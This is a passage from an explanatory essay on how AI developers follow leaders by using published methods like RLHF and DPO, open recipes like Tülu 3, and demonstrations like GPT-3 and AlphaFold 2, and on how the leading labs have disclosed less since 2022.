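Meta's 2023 list of public preference datasets includes two older sets from OpenAI but not InstructGPT's comparisons. Followers also lacked the prompts. Customers supplied all the prompts OpenAI used for reinforcement learning and four-fifths of those it used for the reward model, and a developer without a product could not collect prompts this way. Public collections of language tasks were a poor substitute. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on two of them, FLAN and T0, and labellers preferred InstructGPT to the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time. Those collections consist largely of tasks that a computer can grade, such as classification, while most customers wanted open-ended writing or ideas.

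The labelling guidelines were incomplete too. OpenAI revised them throughout the project and published the version used for the final evaluation. Labellers usually put truthfulness and harmlessness first in that evaluation, but they had put helpfulness first when labelling the training data. A follower that gave the published guidelines to its own labellers would therefore have trained for different priorities from OpenAI's. The ChatGPT announcement included no dataset sizes or settings, and the leading laboratories disclosed even less about later models.

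Public datasets filled some of the gap. Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, and the academic paper *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) used them with Meta's smallest Llama 2 model to study reward models without collecting new labels. Researchers also began to replace the human judges. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) describes two common substitutes: reward models trained on real or synthetic preferences, and language models that judge answers directly.

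### Training without a reward model

PPO remained awkward for small teams. In OpenAI's setup, a developer has to run four networks (the model in training, its starting version, the reward model and the value function) and keep generating new answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford University, showed how to train a model without a reward model, a value function or answers generated during training.

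They began with the objective OpenAI had published, a high reward minus the drift penalty. Mathematicians already knew the form of the best possible model for that objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The model takes its starting probabilities and raises those of high-reward answers. *Z*(*x*) makes the probabilities add up to one, and computing it would mean summing over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues turned the equation round to express the reward in terms of the model:

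$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The pairwise loss depends only on the gap between two rewards for the same prompt, so *Z*(*x*) cancels. What remains is a loss for the language model itself:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_1 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_1 \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_2 \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_2 \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose β is 0.1, and training has made the preferred answer 150 times more likely and the rejected one 150 times less likely. The implied rewards are then about 0.5 and −0.5, a gap of 1, and the loss is 0.31, as in the earlier example. A developer can lower this loss with ordinary supervised training on a fixed file of comparisons.

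Direct preference optimisation (DPO) matched or beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO) in Rafailov and colleagues' tests on summaries and short dialogues, though their models had at most 6 billion parameters. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes DPO as much simpler to implement and more stable to train. Academics derived DPO, but they could do so only because OpenAI had published the training objective.

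### Preferences from models

The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, used DPO on models of up to 405 billion parameters. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) started from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. They say they combined partial details of proprietary methods with academic research and new techniques. They released their data, code and training settings. At the time, no developer had released the post-training data for any of the 50 highest-ranked models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots.

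They replaced the human labellers with a model. For each prompt, four models drawn from a pool wrote answers, and OpenAI's GPT-4o rated every answer from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. The answer with the highest average became the preferred one, and a randomly chosen lower-rated answer became the rejected one. In place of prompts from OpenAI's customers, the team took real conversations from a public collection called WildChat and had models invent tasks for some 250,000 fictional personas.

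| Model | Demonstrations | Preference data | Judge | Training after demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, 2022 | about 13,000 prompts | rankings for 33,000 prompts | contractors | PPO |
| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 | 27,540, after public data | 1.4 million comparisons, plus public sets | contractors | fine-tuning on best answers, then PPO |
| Tülu 3, 2024 | 939,344 prompts | 354,192 pairs | GPT-4o | DPO, then rewards from checkable answers |

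For the 70-billion-parameter model, DPO raised the average benchmark score from 72.6 to 76.2, and the final stage did not change it. Meta's own post-trained version of the same base model scored 74.1. The lead over Meta is not large, since changing only the random seed of the supervised stage moved the average between 70.0 and 72.6. Lambert and colleagues had also used these benchmarks to guide their choices.

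The choice of judge made little difference. In a Tülu 3 trial with 10,000 prompts, models trained on GPT-4o's ratings averaged 57.3, and those trained on ratings from the largest Llama 3.1, which has open weights, averaged 57.2. But Tülu 3 relied partly on distillation, because GPT-4o also wrote solutions to about 220,000 mathematics problems for the demonstrations, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 35,000 Python programs.

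Its documentation covers smaller choices that the InstructGPT paper left unspecified. Adding new prompts improved DPO, but adding more pairs of answers to the same prompts did not. Including the model's own answers in the pairs also helped. The team found that its early models scored worse than models trained with other software, largely because a widely used library averaged the loss incorrectly when it split a batch into parts.

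### Public recipes in 2025 and 2026

Many later projects reuse Tülu 3's recipe or data. The institute's own OLMo models were trained with the same sequence of demonstrations, DPO and checkable rewards, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). *SPT* (2026) uses Tülu 3's demonstrations and checkable problems to train a model with only 360 million parameters.

Other developers have changed the mix of training methods. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), which describes a family of open Swiss models, compares several combinations on IFEval, a test of whether a model obeys precise instructions. Demonstrations alone gave 80.2%, and adding DPO on a fixed set of pairs gave 80.0%. Online DPO, which uses new answers from the model being trained, reached 86.1%. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards reached 85.8%, and following it with online DPO raised the score to 89.6%. On a second instruction test, DPO on fixed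 pairs raised the score by about three points, and online DPO raised it more.

Developers have also returned to using a separate reward model, which they can now download for free. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe with no new human labels, uses a public reward model to score the answers the model writes during training. Its developers chose this over DPO so that the model would learn from its own answers. They took prompts from Anthropic's old preference dataset but ignored its human labels, and found that using the prompts unfiltered made the model noticeably worse at coding.

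For open-ended tasks, some developers now use rubrics, which are lists of explicit criteria. A language model checks each criterion and combines the results into a single reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes rubrics as a way to extend reinforcement learning beyond mathematics and code, though training with them depends heavily on how well the language model judges.

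## What is it worth to know that a capability can be reached?

The papers on scaling laws and human feedback included formulas, settings and measured results. Later developers often get only a product launch, a few benchmark scores and perhaps a short talk. They still learn that the capability can be reached, and simple arithmetic shows when that knowledge alone is valuable.

### Deciding whether to start

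Suppose a project costs 10 and pays 50 if it succeeds. If the chance of success is *p*, the expected gain is 50*p* − 10, so the project breaks even at 20%. A company that puts its chance at 10% expects to lose 5 and should turn the project down, but at 60% it expects to gain 20 and should go ahead.

Another developer's demonstration can cause a jump that large because *p* is the product of *q*, the chance that anyone could reach the capability with current methods, and *s*, the chance that the company's own team would succeed if others could. A company that puts *q* at one in six and *s* at 60% gets a *p* of 10%. Once someone has shown the capability, *q* is 1 and *p* is 60%, although the company's team is no better than before and knows nothing about the method.

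The table works this out for three invented companies.

| Company | Chance that the capability is reachable | Chance that the team succeeds if it is | Expected gain before the demonstration | Expected gain after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable but doubtful | 1 in 6 | 60% | −5 | +20 |
| Capable and convinced | 90% | 60% | +17 | +20 |
| Inexperienced and doubtful | 1 in 6 | 15% | −8.75 | −2.5 |

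Only the capable but doubtful company changes its decision. It would otherwise have done nothing, so the demonstration is worth 20 to it. The convinced company would have spent the same money anyway. The inexperienced company lacks what Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity, so the project remains a bad bet for it no matter how sure it is that others can succeed.

These figures assume the prize stays at 50. The second developer usually gains less, because the pioneer already has the customers or the scientific credit. If the prize fell below about 17, even the capable company would refuse a project it now knew to be feasible. But a launch can also raise a follower's estimate of the prize by showing how many people want the product, which a laboratory experiment could not show.

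### Deciding whether to keep going

Research usually takes several attempts, and knowing that success is possible also affects how a team interprets the failed ones. Suppose a pioneer has ten equally likely routes to a capability, at most one of which works, and sees a 50% chance that any of them does. Each route then has a 5% chance of being the right one. After five routes fail, the other five account for 25 percentage points of the original probability, compared with 50 for the possibility that nothing works. The pioneer's estimate of the chance that any route works therefore falls to 25/75, or one third.

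A follower who knows that one route works draws the opposite conclusion from the same five failures. The working route must be among the five that are left, so each now has a 20% chance of being the right one, up from 10% at the start.

This pioneer should also continue if every attempt costs the same and the search was worth starting, because the chance that the next route works has risen from 5% to 6.7%. Giving up makes more sense once we account for researchers trying their best ideas first. Suppose the first five routes have an 8% chance each and the last five only 2% each, which still adds up to 50%. After five failures, the pioneer gives the next route a 3.3% chance, while the follower still gives it 20%. If each attempt costs 1 and success pays 15, the pioneer should stop there and the follower should continue, through all ten routes if necessary.

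A training run may fail because the idea is bad or because the code has a bug. A team that knows the goal is reachable has more reason to look for the bug.

Knowing that a capability can be reached doesn't shorten the search for a method that works. With ten equally likely methods and no other information, a follower needs 5.5 attempts on average to find the right one. A hint can reduce that number. For example, if the pioneer's system responds too quickly to be using six of the ten methods, four remain and the average falls to 2.5 attempts. A company with enough chips to try every method at once would save no time from the hint, but it would pay for four attempts rather than ten.

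Most demonstrations include hints of this kind. Outsiders can see a product's price, speed and characteristic mistakes, and they often know what its makers worked on before. They therefore rarely learn only that a capability is feasible.

### A rival's success as information

Economists often model experimentation as a slot machine that may or may not pay out. Several players can pull the lever, each pull costs money, and everybody sees the results. After one payout, all the players know that the machine is worth playing, whoever paid for that pull. Each player therefore has a reason to wait for the others, and the group experiments too little.

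AI developers see less than these players do, because companies announce their successes and rarely publish their failures. A follower learns much less from a rival's silence about a capability than from an announcement, since the silent rival may not have tried, may have tried and failed, or may have succeeded and decided to wait before announcing it.

The destruction of Hiroshima in August 1945 spurred the Soviet Union to expand its modest atomic bomb programme enormously, much as the first calculation would predict. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years later. But Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, had passed Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely copied it. We therefore can't infer from those four years how long the work would have taken if Soviet scientists had known only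 that a bomb was possible.

### GPT-3 and the models that followed it

The best-documented case among language models is GPT-3, which OpenAI made public in May 2020. In *Understanding the diffusion of large language models* (Rethink Priorities, 2022), Ben Cottier investigated how other developers came to have similar models. He studied nine models, including GPT-3, and estimated when each was ready, how much compute it took and how many people built it. He also questioned researchers who had worked on large language models.

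Cottier counted a model as GPT-3-like if it was dense, learned by predicting text and took at least 10²³ FLOP to train. Seven of his nine models qualified. The other two were clearly weaker, but he included them because they were interesting for other reasons.

He looked for four mechanisms by which a model, or the means to build one, could reach another developer:

- Open publication, in which the original developer makes the model or other material public.
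- Replication, in which another developer trains a model with the same architecture from scratch and comes within 2% of the original's benchmark scores.
- Incremental research, in which a developer makes a fairly small change to an existing method and gets a comparable or better result.
- Multiple discovery, in which two developers arrive at the same result independently.

If followers were already developing similar models independently, they did not need the demonstration. Cottier doubted that such multiple discovery was a major factor. The next GPT-3-like model to be announced was HyperCLOVA, which the South Korean company Naver presented a year later. He estimated that building such a model from scratch took less than a year, which suggests that most of the followers' projects began after GPT-3 appeared.

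Developers usually produced GPT-3-like models through incremental research. Cottier found nine models built this way before May 2022, and none of their developers made the weights widely available. He suspected that companies preferred to change something, such as the size or the language, because a new result attracts more attention than a copy.

DeepMind was the quickest to outperform GPT-3. It finished training Gopher, a larger model, in December 2020, seven months after OpenAI's paper. Geoffrey Irving, a senior member of the Gopher team, told Cottier that colleagues had begun scaling up language models soon after he joined DeepMind in October 2019, so the seven months do not measure how long it takes to respond to a demonstration. Cottier also guessed that OpenAI had finished training GPT-3 in October 2019 and held the paper back, which would put the two finished models about fourteen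 months apart.

Meta released OPT-175B, the first successful attempt at an explicit copy of GPT-3, in May 2022, 23 months after the original. The two models have the same number of parameters. According to Cottier, Meta's team produced the trained model in only 78 days, including 33 days of training, and published about four months later. The project must therefore have begun about sixteen months after GPT-3 appeared, when the job had become much cheaper. On the 14 benchmarks for which both developers reported results, OPT-175B scored about 2% lower on average. Cottier accepted that as equally good, but added in January 2023 that OPT-175B was very likely significantly worse overall.

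EleutherAI, an independent research collective, also tried to replicate GPT-3 and failed. Its best model, GPT-NeoX-20B, had 20 billion parameters, used about a sixth as much training compute as GPT-3 and performed significantly worse. The group knew the goal was reachable and could read OpenAI's paper, but it couldn't get enough chips. One of its lead developers put the chance that the team had the necessary skills at 40–50%, and Cottier thought that was probably too high.

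### What sped the followers up

Cottier ranked the things that made it easier or more likely for others to build a GPT-3-like model. Publicity about GPT-3's capabilities came first, sponsored computing power second and free software for large-scale training third. The ranking covers extra help and leaves out basic necessities. He ranked access to compute as the largest obstacle and the shortage of engineering and machine-learning expertise as the second largest.

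DeepMind and Google already had the chips, the data and the engineers. According to Rethink Priorities, they seemed to lack the insight that models like GPT-3 would be so useful and the benefits of scaling so predictable. They resemble the capable but doubtful company in the table. A former Google engineer told Cottier that Google clearly had the resources to reach GPT-3's scale before OpenAI did, but that she was unsure it would have been a priority.

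Cottier used "publicity" to mean both attention and the belief that a result is worth pursuing. The timing of Google searches for GPT-3 suggests that seeing the model work mattered more to the public than reading how OpenAI had made it. OpenAI published the paper on 28 May 2020 without its usual blog post, and searches stayed at 1–2% of their later peak for about six weeks. They rose sharply after 11 July, when people with early access began posting examples on Twitter. The most popular posts showed GPT-3 writing working computer code. Researchers at rival laboratories could already read the paper in May, and Cottier was very uncertain whether the excitement in July changed any of their plans.

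Cottier's best guess was that GPT-3 sped up work on larger language models at DeepMind and Google by six months, with a 90% interval of 1 to 18 months. He started by estimating when the field would have expected a model of GPT-3's size. Extending the average trend in training compute gave June 2022, about two years after the actual date. Some language models had always been well above that trend, and allowing for them gave July 2020, two months after the actual date. A researcher at an AI safety laboratory suggested that GPT-3 had sped up other laboratories by about a year. Cottier weighted these three estimates at 30%, 50% and 20%, which gave an average of eleven months.

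He then lowered the figure to six, partly because the former Google engineer had found GPT-3 impressive as engineering but not surprising, and partly because interest in such models had been growing since 2018. Irving said that GPT-3 "did add an organizational push" at DeepMind, which suggests that it had some effect.

The six-month estimate is one analyst's judgement, based on trend lines and the recollections of a few people. It depends heavily on how he weighted the estimates behind it, because the two calculated from trends are almost two years apart. Cottier said he knew almost nothing about DeepMind's and Google's plans at the time. If the low end of his interval is right, the demonstration hardly mattered.

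GPT-3 is also a poor test of how much it helps to know only that a capability is feasible, because OpenAI's paper described the method and Kaplan's scaling laws had been public since January 2020. Cottier could not tell whether DeepMind and Google had responded to inside information, the paper, the publicity or some mixture of them. He estimated that if the papers had not come out, it would have taken six months for anyone else to discover a model like GPT-3 and six months to discover the scaling laws, with the same uncertainty interval for both.

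A developer can postpone publication so that others learn later that a capability can be reached. Cottier estimated that OpenAI could have published the GPT-3 paper four months earlier, and DeepMind the Gopher paper nine months earlier. An OpenAI employee described the GPT-3 delay as deliberate, and Irving said that DeepMind withheld Gopher's code and weights to limit the spread of things that could cause harm. Cottier thought both delays had probably slowed followers significantly, but he did not estimate by how much.

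### AlphaFold 2 and RoseTTAFold

Before o1, DeepMind also showed what it could do in biology while withholding most of its method. Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into complicated shapes, and for decades biologists tried to predict the shape from the sequence. Every two years they test their programs on new structures in a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). At CASP14, in late 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 was far more accurate than every other entry. DeepMind outlined the design in a short talk but did not publish the full method until July 2021.

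The result unsettled other researchers. Minkyung Baek, then a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Washington, said, "It felt like I just lost my job", according to Endpoints News' *They have shown that this is not some impossible thing*. A demonstration can discourage other researchers because the credit for being first is gone. However, nobody outside DeepMind could use AlphaFold 2 yet, so they still had a lot to gain from building something like it.

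Baek and her colleagues in David Baker's laboratory then built RoseTTAFold, which they describe in Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*. By 15 May 2021, about half a year after the contest, RoseTTAFold was running in a continuous public test of prediction programs. The team posted a preprint in June, as GeekWire reported, and *Science* published the paper on 15 July, the same day DeepMind's full paper came out in *Nature*. DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, told Fortune (2021) that publishing it was a first step towards keeping a promise to share the company's methods.

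Baek and colleagues list five ideas from DeepMind's talk. AlphaFold 2 started from aligned sequences of related proteins, whereas earlier programs had used statistics calculated from them. It replaced convolution, which combines neighbouring pieces of data, with attention, which is better at relating amino acids far apart on the chain. It processed the sequences and a map of distances between amino acids in two parallel tracks, which repeatedly exchanged information. Another network adjusted the positions of the atoms directly. Finally, DeepMind trained the whole system together, working back from errors in the predicted 3D structure to the input sequence.

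Baker told *Science* that "Our work is really based on their advances", as GeekWire noted. The talk had given his group much more than proof that accurate prediction was possible. It was like ruling out many of the ten routes in the earlier example.

Without a published method, the team still had to try many ways of passing information between the parts of the network, using different combinations of the five ideas. Its first success, a two-track network, was considerably better than trRosetta, the group's earlier program. The researchers then added a third track for the 3D coordinates, so that all three kinds of information could influence one another throughout. In AlphaFold 2, as they understood it, the work on 3D coordinates began only after the other two tracks had finished.

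The third track improved the results even though the training data stayed the same. AlphaFold 2 had no third track and still did better, so the team had found a different way to get close to its results rather than rediscovering part of DeepMind's design.

Accounts differ on how close RoseTTAFold came to AlphaFold 2. The UW Medicine press release *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* said that the researchers had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance. The paper makes a weaker claim, describing accuracy "approaching" DeepMind's on the CASP14 proteins and stating that RoseTTAFold was still not as good as AlphaFold 2. RoseTTAFold did clearly beat the next-best groups from the contest, including Baker's own entry, which had come second.

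RoseTTAFold outperformed every other program in the continuous public test on 69 medium and hard proteins, but the paper does not name AlphaFold 2 among the competitors. RoseTTAFold also helped researchers determine four crystal structures that earlier attempts had failed to solve, and trRosetta's predictions were not good enough for any of the four. RoseTTAFold's developers had therefore gained a useful capability, even though they had not matched AlphaFold 2.

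Baek and colleagues offer several possible reasons for the remaining gap. Their hardware limited the size of the networks they could try. Their chips had too little memory to train on large proteins whole, so they used pieces that added up to 260 amino acids. DeepMind may also have had a better architecture or training objective, and it used much more computation for each prediction. It reported running several chips for days on a single protein. The fastest version of RoseTTAFold needed about ten minutes on one ordinary graphics card for a protein of fewer than 400 amino acids, after about an hour and a half of searching databases for related sequences and structures.

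Baker's group was unusually well placed to follow. *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, a blog post on the contest by the computational biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, lists people in the field whom he considers at least as capable as himself. The list includes Baker and Sergey Ovchinnikov, who both co-wrote the RoseTTAFold paper. The news from CASP14 was available to the whole field, yet none of the other programs in the public test matched RoseTTAFold the following spring. Some of those programs may not have changed since the contest, so this is only weak evidence that the talk was of little use without an experienced team.

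Comparing the half-year in this case with the 23 months that Meta took to copy GPT-3 doesn't show that the published method made no difference, because the obstacles were too different. Biologists have a large public database of known protein structures, and a university laboratory could afford to train a useful network on it. Developers following GPT-3 needed millions of dollars' worth of computing to produce anything comparable. Cottier gave a similar explanation for how quickly smaller developers matched DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. Stable Diffusion, one of the rival systems, took about a sixth of GPT-3's training compute, on chips that could be six times as efficient.

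Knowing the full method changed what later developers chose to do. After DeepMind released AlphaFold 2's code, many teams built on it for the next contest, CASP15, in late 2022, according to Communications of the ACM. AlphaFold 2 still gave better results on average at CASP15 than RoseTTAFold. In the same year, a consortium released OpenFold, a streamlined version of AlphaFold 2 that AlQuraishi developed.

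DeepMind was less open with the next version, AlphaFold 3. MIT News reports that it was not fully open source and that its terms ruled out commercial use, which set off a worldwide race to build a version that companies could use. MIT researchers released one called Boltz-1. They began with the same approach as AlphaFold 3, so this time the followers had a method to copy and were competing to provide access to it.

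## What have the leading labs stopped disclosing since 2022?

Developers who set out to match GPT-3 could read how OpenAI had built it. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it published another long report but left out most of that information. Google also became more secretive, as did Meta later.

### From the GPT-3 paper to the GPT-4 report

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) described GPT-3 in enough detail for Meta to attempt a copy. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) mainly covered GPT-4's capabilities and risks. The table compares what OpenAI disclosed about the two models.

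| | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | GPT-4 report, March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 175 billion parameters, plus seven smaller versions | withheld |
| Architecture | 96 layers, each 12,288 units wide, with the attention pattern and context length | "Transformer-style" |
| Data | 300 billion tokens from five collections, with the share of each | public and licensed data, no amounts |
| Data cleaning | filtering and removal of duplicates, step by step | withheld |
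| Compute | 3.14×10²³ FLOP | withheld |
| Hardware | Nvidia V100 chips in a Microsoft cluster | withheld |
| Training method | optimiser, batch size and learning-rate schedule | next-token prediction, then RLHF, no settings |

The earlier paper, on GPT-3, described its handling of data in enough detail that a later developer could copy it without running any experiments. OpenAI trained a simple classifier to tell curated text, such as Wikipedia and books, from raw web pages, and mostly kept the pages that looked like curated text. Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed web text to 570 gigabytes. Training went through Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web pages.

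The GPT-3 paper had gaps too. OpenAI identified two of the training datasets only as "Books1" and "Books2" and did not say how many chips it had used.

OpenAI withheld GPT-4's parameter count, the number of tokens it was trained on, and its training compute. Any two of these figures would have been enough to calculate the third approximately, because compute is roughly six times parameters times tokens. For GPT-3, 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion gives 3.15×10²³ FLOP, almost exactly the published number.

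It did publish one result that would interest a follower. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its final loss with a scaling law:

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + c$$

*C* is the training compute, and *a*, *b* and *c* are fitted constants. OpenAI fitted the curve to models that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and it accurately predicted GPT-4's loss. Using models with at most a thousandth of the compute, OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success rate on most of the problems in a programming test. It did not state the constants, and its charts set GPT-4's compute at 1, so readers can't tell how many operations it took to train any of the models. Later developers still learned that small runs could predict a frontier model's loss, which makes an expensive run less risky.

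OpenAI also reported that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions before and after RLHF. A later developer who wanted similar exam results could therefore guess that most of the work needed was in pretraining.

### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI attributed the omissions to "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models like GPT-4". It said it planned to share further technical details with outside parties who could advise it on weighing these concerns against the scientific value of openness.

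Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, defended the decision in an interview with The Verge. He said of the company's earlier openness, "Flat out, we were wrong" (Fortune, 2023), and argued that it makes no sense to open-source AI if it is going to become extremely powerful. But when the interviewer asked specifically about GPT-4, he put competition first, saying that the model had been hard to develop and that many companies wanted to do the same thing, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *How OpenAI Fooled Us All*.

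Stanford eCorner's clip *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (April 2023) shows Sutskever making a more qualified argument. He said that open-source AI keeps power from concentrating in the companies that build it, but that open-sourcing the powerful models of the future would be irresponsible. He added that current models were not that capable. If so, safety was a weak reason for withholding GPT-4's details in 2023, and competition probably mattered more. Sutskever was also mostly arguing against open-sourcing, which is a much bigger step than stating a model's size in a paper.

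Critics objected most to the secrecy about data. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be* quotes Ben Schmidt of the AI company Nomic, who complained, with only slight exaggeration, that OpenAI had written 98 pages and disclosed "nothing" about the contents of its training set.

In January 2025, soon after DeepSeek released its R1 model, a Reddit user asked OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, whether the company would consider publishing its research. Altman replied that he personally thought OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’* (2025). He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed and that changing course was not its highest priority.

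### Google's two PaLM models

Google also disclosed less about the second generation of its PaLM language models than about the first. It disclosed that the first, from 2022, had up to 540 billion parameters, a figure repeated in *Survey of different Large Language Model Architectures* (2024). *A Reality check of the benefits of LLM in business* (2024) notes that Google did not publish the size of PaLM 2, which it launched in May 2023. Futurum Group, an analyst firm, pointed out that Google's PaLM 2 paper described its data sources only in broad categories, such as web documents and books. The firm expected Google and Microsoft to keep concealing their sources as competition grew.

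Google described PaLM 2 on its website as smaller than PaLM, trained on more multilingual text and built with "compute-optimal scaling", the rule DeepMind had published with Chinchilla more than a year earlier. Other developers learned that Google was now using this rule, but not the model's size or how much data it was trained on.

### DeepMind's publication rules

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former researchers, according to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025). DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. Three former researchers said DeepMind was most reluctant to share innovations that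 competitors could use, or results that made Google's Gemini models look bad. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models.

DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing and that the new policies would preserve its teams' ability to contribute to outside research.

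DeepMind had already taken many months to publish its papers on Gopher and AlphaFold 2, and the embargo made such delays routine for a whole class of papers. A six-month delay is long in a field where followers sometimes catch up within a year, but they still get the paper eventually. The stricter review could matter more if it stops some papers from being published at all.

*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August 2026 that tighter publication rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to people who want to do research. That was the view of researchers at Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff. The firm estimated that DeepMind was hiring about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki's founder said the decline coincided with the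 tighter rules.

The evidence for this is thin. The two trends overlapped, but so did several others. Current and former employees told Nolan about large offers from rivals, shares in companies about to go public, low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. One former engineer complained that people who had joined a research lab suddenly had to build products. Fortune's *How stalled models, missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026) points to problems with Google's models and to exhausted staff. Fortune (2026) also suggests that John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, would have left for Anthropic only because he saw a better scientific opportunity there.

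The leavers' destinations also seem inconsistent with a strong wish to publish. Of those who left DeepMind in the year before Zeki's analysis, 25% went to Anthropic and 14% to OpenAI, neither of which publishes the training methods behind its main models. Another 21% went to Meta. If the publication rules did drive some people out, the rules may have backfired, because a researcher who joins a rival can use what she remembers long before an embargoed paper appears.

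### Meta's change of course

Meta kept publishing detailed reports after OpenAI and Google stopped. In 2023 it described the data and annotation work behind Llama 2. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, published a year later, reported that Meta's largest model had 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, and described the hardware failures that interrupted training.

Meta released Llama 4 in 2025 with open weights but no technical report, as Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) notes. Other developers could run and examine the model, but Meta no longer told them how it was made. In 2026, Meta also withheld the weights of its next flagship model, Muse Spark.

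A company can evidently stop documenting its flagship models while its researchers continue to publish useful methods. In late 2025, for example, Khatri and colleagues, several of them at Meta, published their large comparison of reinforcement-learning recipes.

### What the Transparency Index measures

The broadest measurement of these changes is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities have published since 2023. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, with one point for each indicator on which a company disclosed enough about its flagship model. Thirty-four indicators cover what goes into a model, such as data, computing power and training methods, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects.

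Seven of the companies prepared their own reports for the 2025 edition, and the researchers gathered public information on the other six. Two researchers then scored each indicator independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. The companies could then challenge their scores.

The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just over 40 in 2025. Mistral, a French developer, dropped 37 points, from 55 to 18, and Meta dropped 29, from 60 to 31. OpenAI lost 14 points, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. Of the six companies scored in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI had the highest scores in 2023 and the lowest in 2025.

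The fall in the average exaggerates the change in companies' behaviour. The 2025 edition added four companies, all with low scores: Alibaba (26), DeepSeek (32), Midjourney (14) and xAI (14). Without them, the average would have been about 49, so they account for roughly half of the drop from 58. Five companies in the 2024 average were also missing from the 2025 edition.

The researchers also changed the test. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and many of the rest became stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point with a vague description of its model's capabilities, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier, and companies that prepare their own reports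 tend to score higher.

Some of the decline is real, though. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, disclosed in 2024 that it used 6×10²³ FLOP to train its flagship model, but gave no such figure in 2025. IBM and another American developer, Writer, both improved their scores considerably despite the stricter test.

The Index covers many topics unrelated to building a model, such as companies' water use, whistleblower protections and government contracts. Even on a generous count, only about a quarter of its indicators cover information that would help someone build one. DeepSeek, for example, scored low even though it had published much more about its training methods than most of the companies that scored higher.

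The scores for data, compute and methods are therefore more informative here than the totals. Companies earned an average of 9.2 of the 34 points, with OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earning at most 3 each and Mistral and Midjourney earning none. The only indicator in this group that a large majority of companies satisfied was naming their supplier of computing power. Amazon, Google, OpenAI and three others also scored nothing for basic information about the model, including its size and architecture, both of which OpenAI had disclosed for GPT-3.

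### What the leading labs still publish

In 2026 the leading laboratories still publish system cards, research on safety and interpretability, and the weights of some models. A system card describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards. It helps later developers mainly as detailed evidence of what is feasible, because it shows which tests a model can now pass but rarely how the laboratory achieved those results.

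Safety research can be more useful to followers. RLHF began partly as safety research before followers used it to build assistants. A new method for making a model follow rules or refuse dangerous requests could help them in the same way. Interpretability research is less likely to explain how to train a model, because it usually studies what happens inside one that is already trained.

Open weights reveal a model's architecture, since anyone can inspect the layers and count the parameters. A later developer that wants to train a better model from scratch still has to work out the data and the training setup. Papers from developers that still publish their pretraining methods in detail are a better source for those methods, and many of these developers are Chinese.

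### Arguments for and against secrecy

Developers have a commercial reason to keep their methods secret. A complete account would give competitors the results of many experiments without their having to run them, and Denain and Wu's estimates suggest that those experiments cost far more than the final training runs. How much this secrecy has slowed later developers is a separate question.

The safety case for withholding training details depends on who might misuse them. Someone who wants help with fraud can use a finished model, so the details matter mainly to companies and governments with enough chips to train their own frontier models. Keeping the details from them could limit the number of organisations with dangerous models, or give the leading developer more time for safety work before rivals catch up. The benefit shrinks if those rivals can soon discover the same methods themselves.

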